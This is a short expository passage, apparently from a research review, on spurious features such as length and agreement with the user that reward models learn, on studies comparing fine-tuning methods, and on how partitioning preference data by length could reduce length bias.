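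There is even less evidence on reward models. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Ye and colleagues describe several spurious features that reward models learn, including answer length and agreement with the user's opinion. They call existing studies of these biases preliminary and note that most examine one bias at a time. They also cite a 2025 study by Shuieh and colleagues that compared fine-tuning methods on data with spurious correlations. Supervised fine-tuning did best on complex tasks that depend heavily on context, while two preference-based methods did well on mathematical reasoning. The study compared training objectives, not ways of partitioning the data.

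To partition for length, a user could easily split pairs of answers by whether people preferred the longer one and give both sets equal weight. Length would then no longer predict the preference. But people may prefer some longer answers because they are more complete. The user would again have to judge how much of the correlation is spurious, because the preferences alone do not show this.
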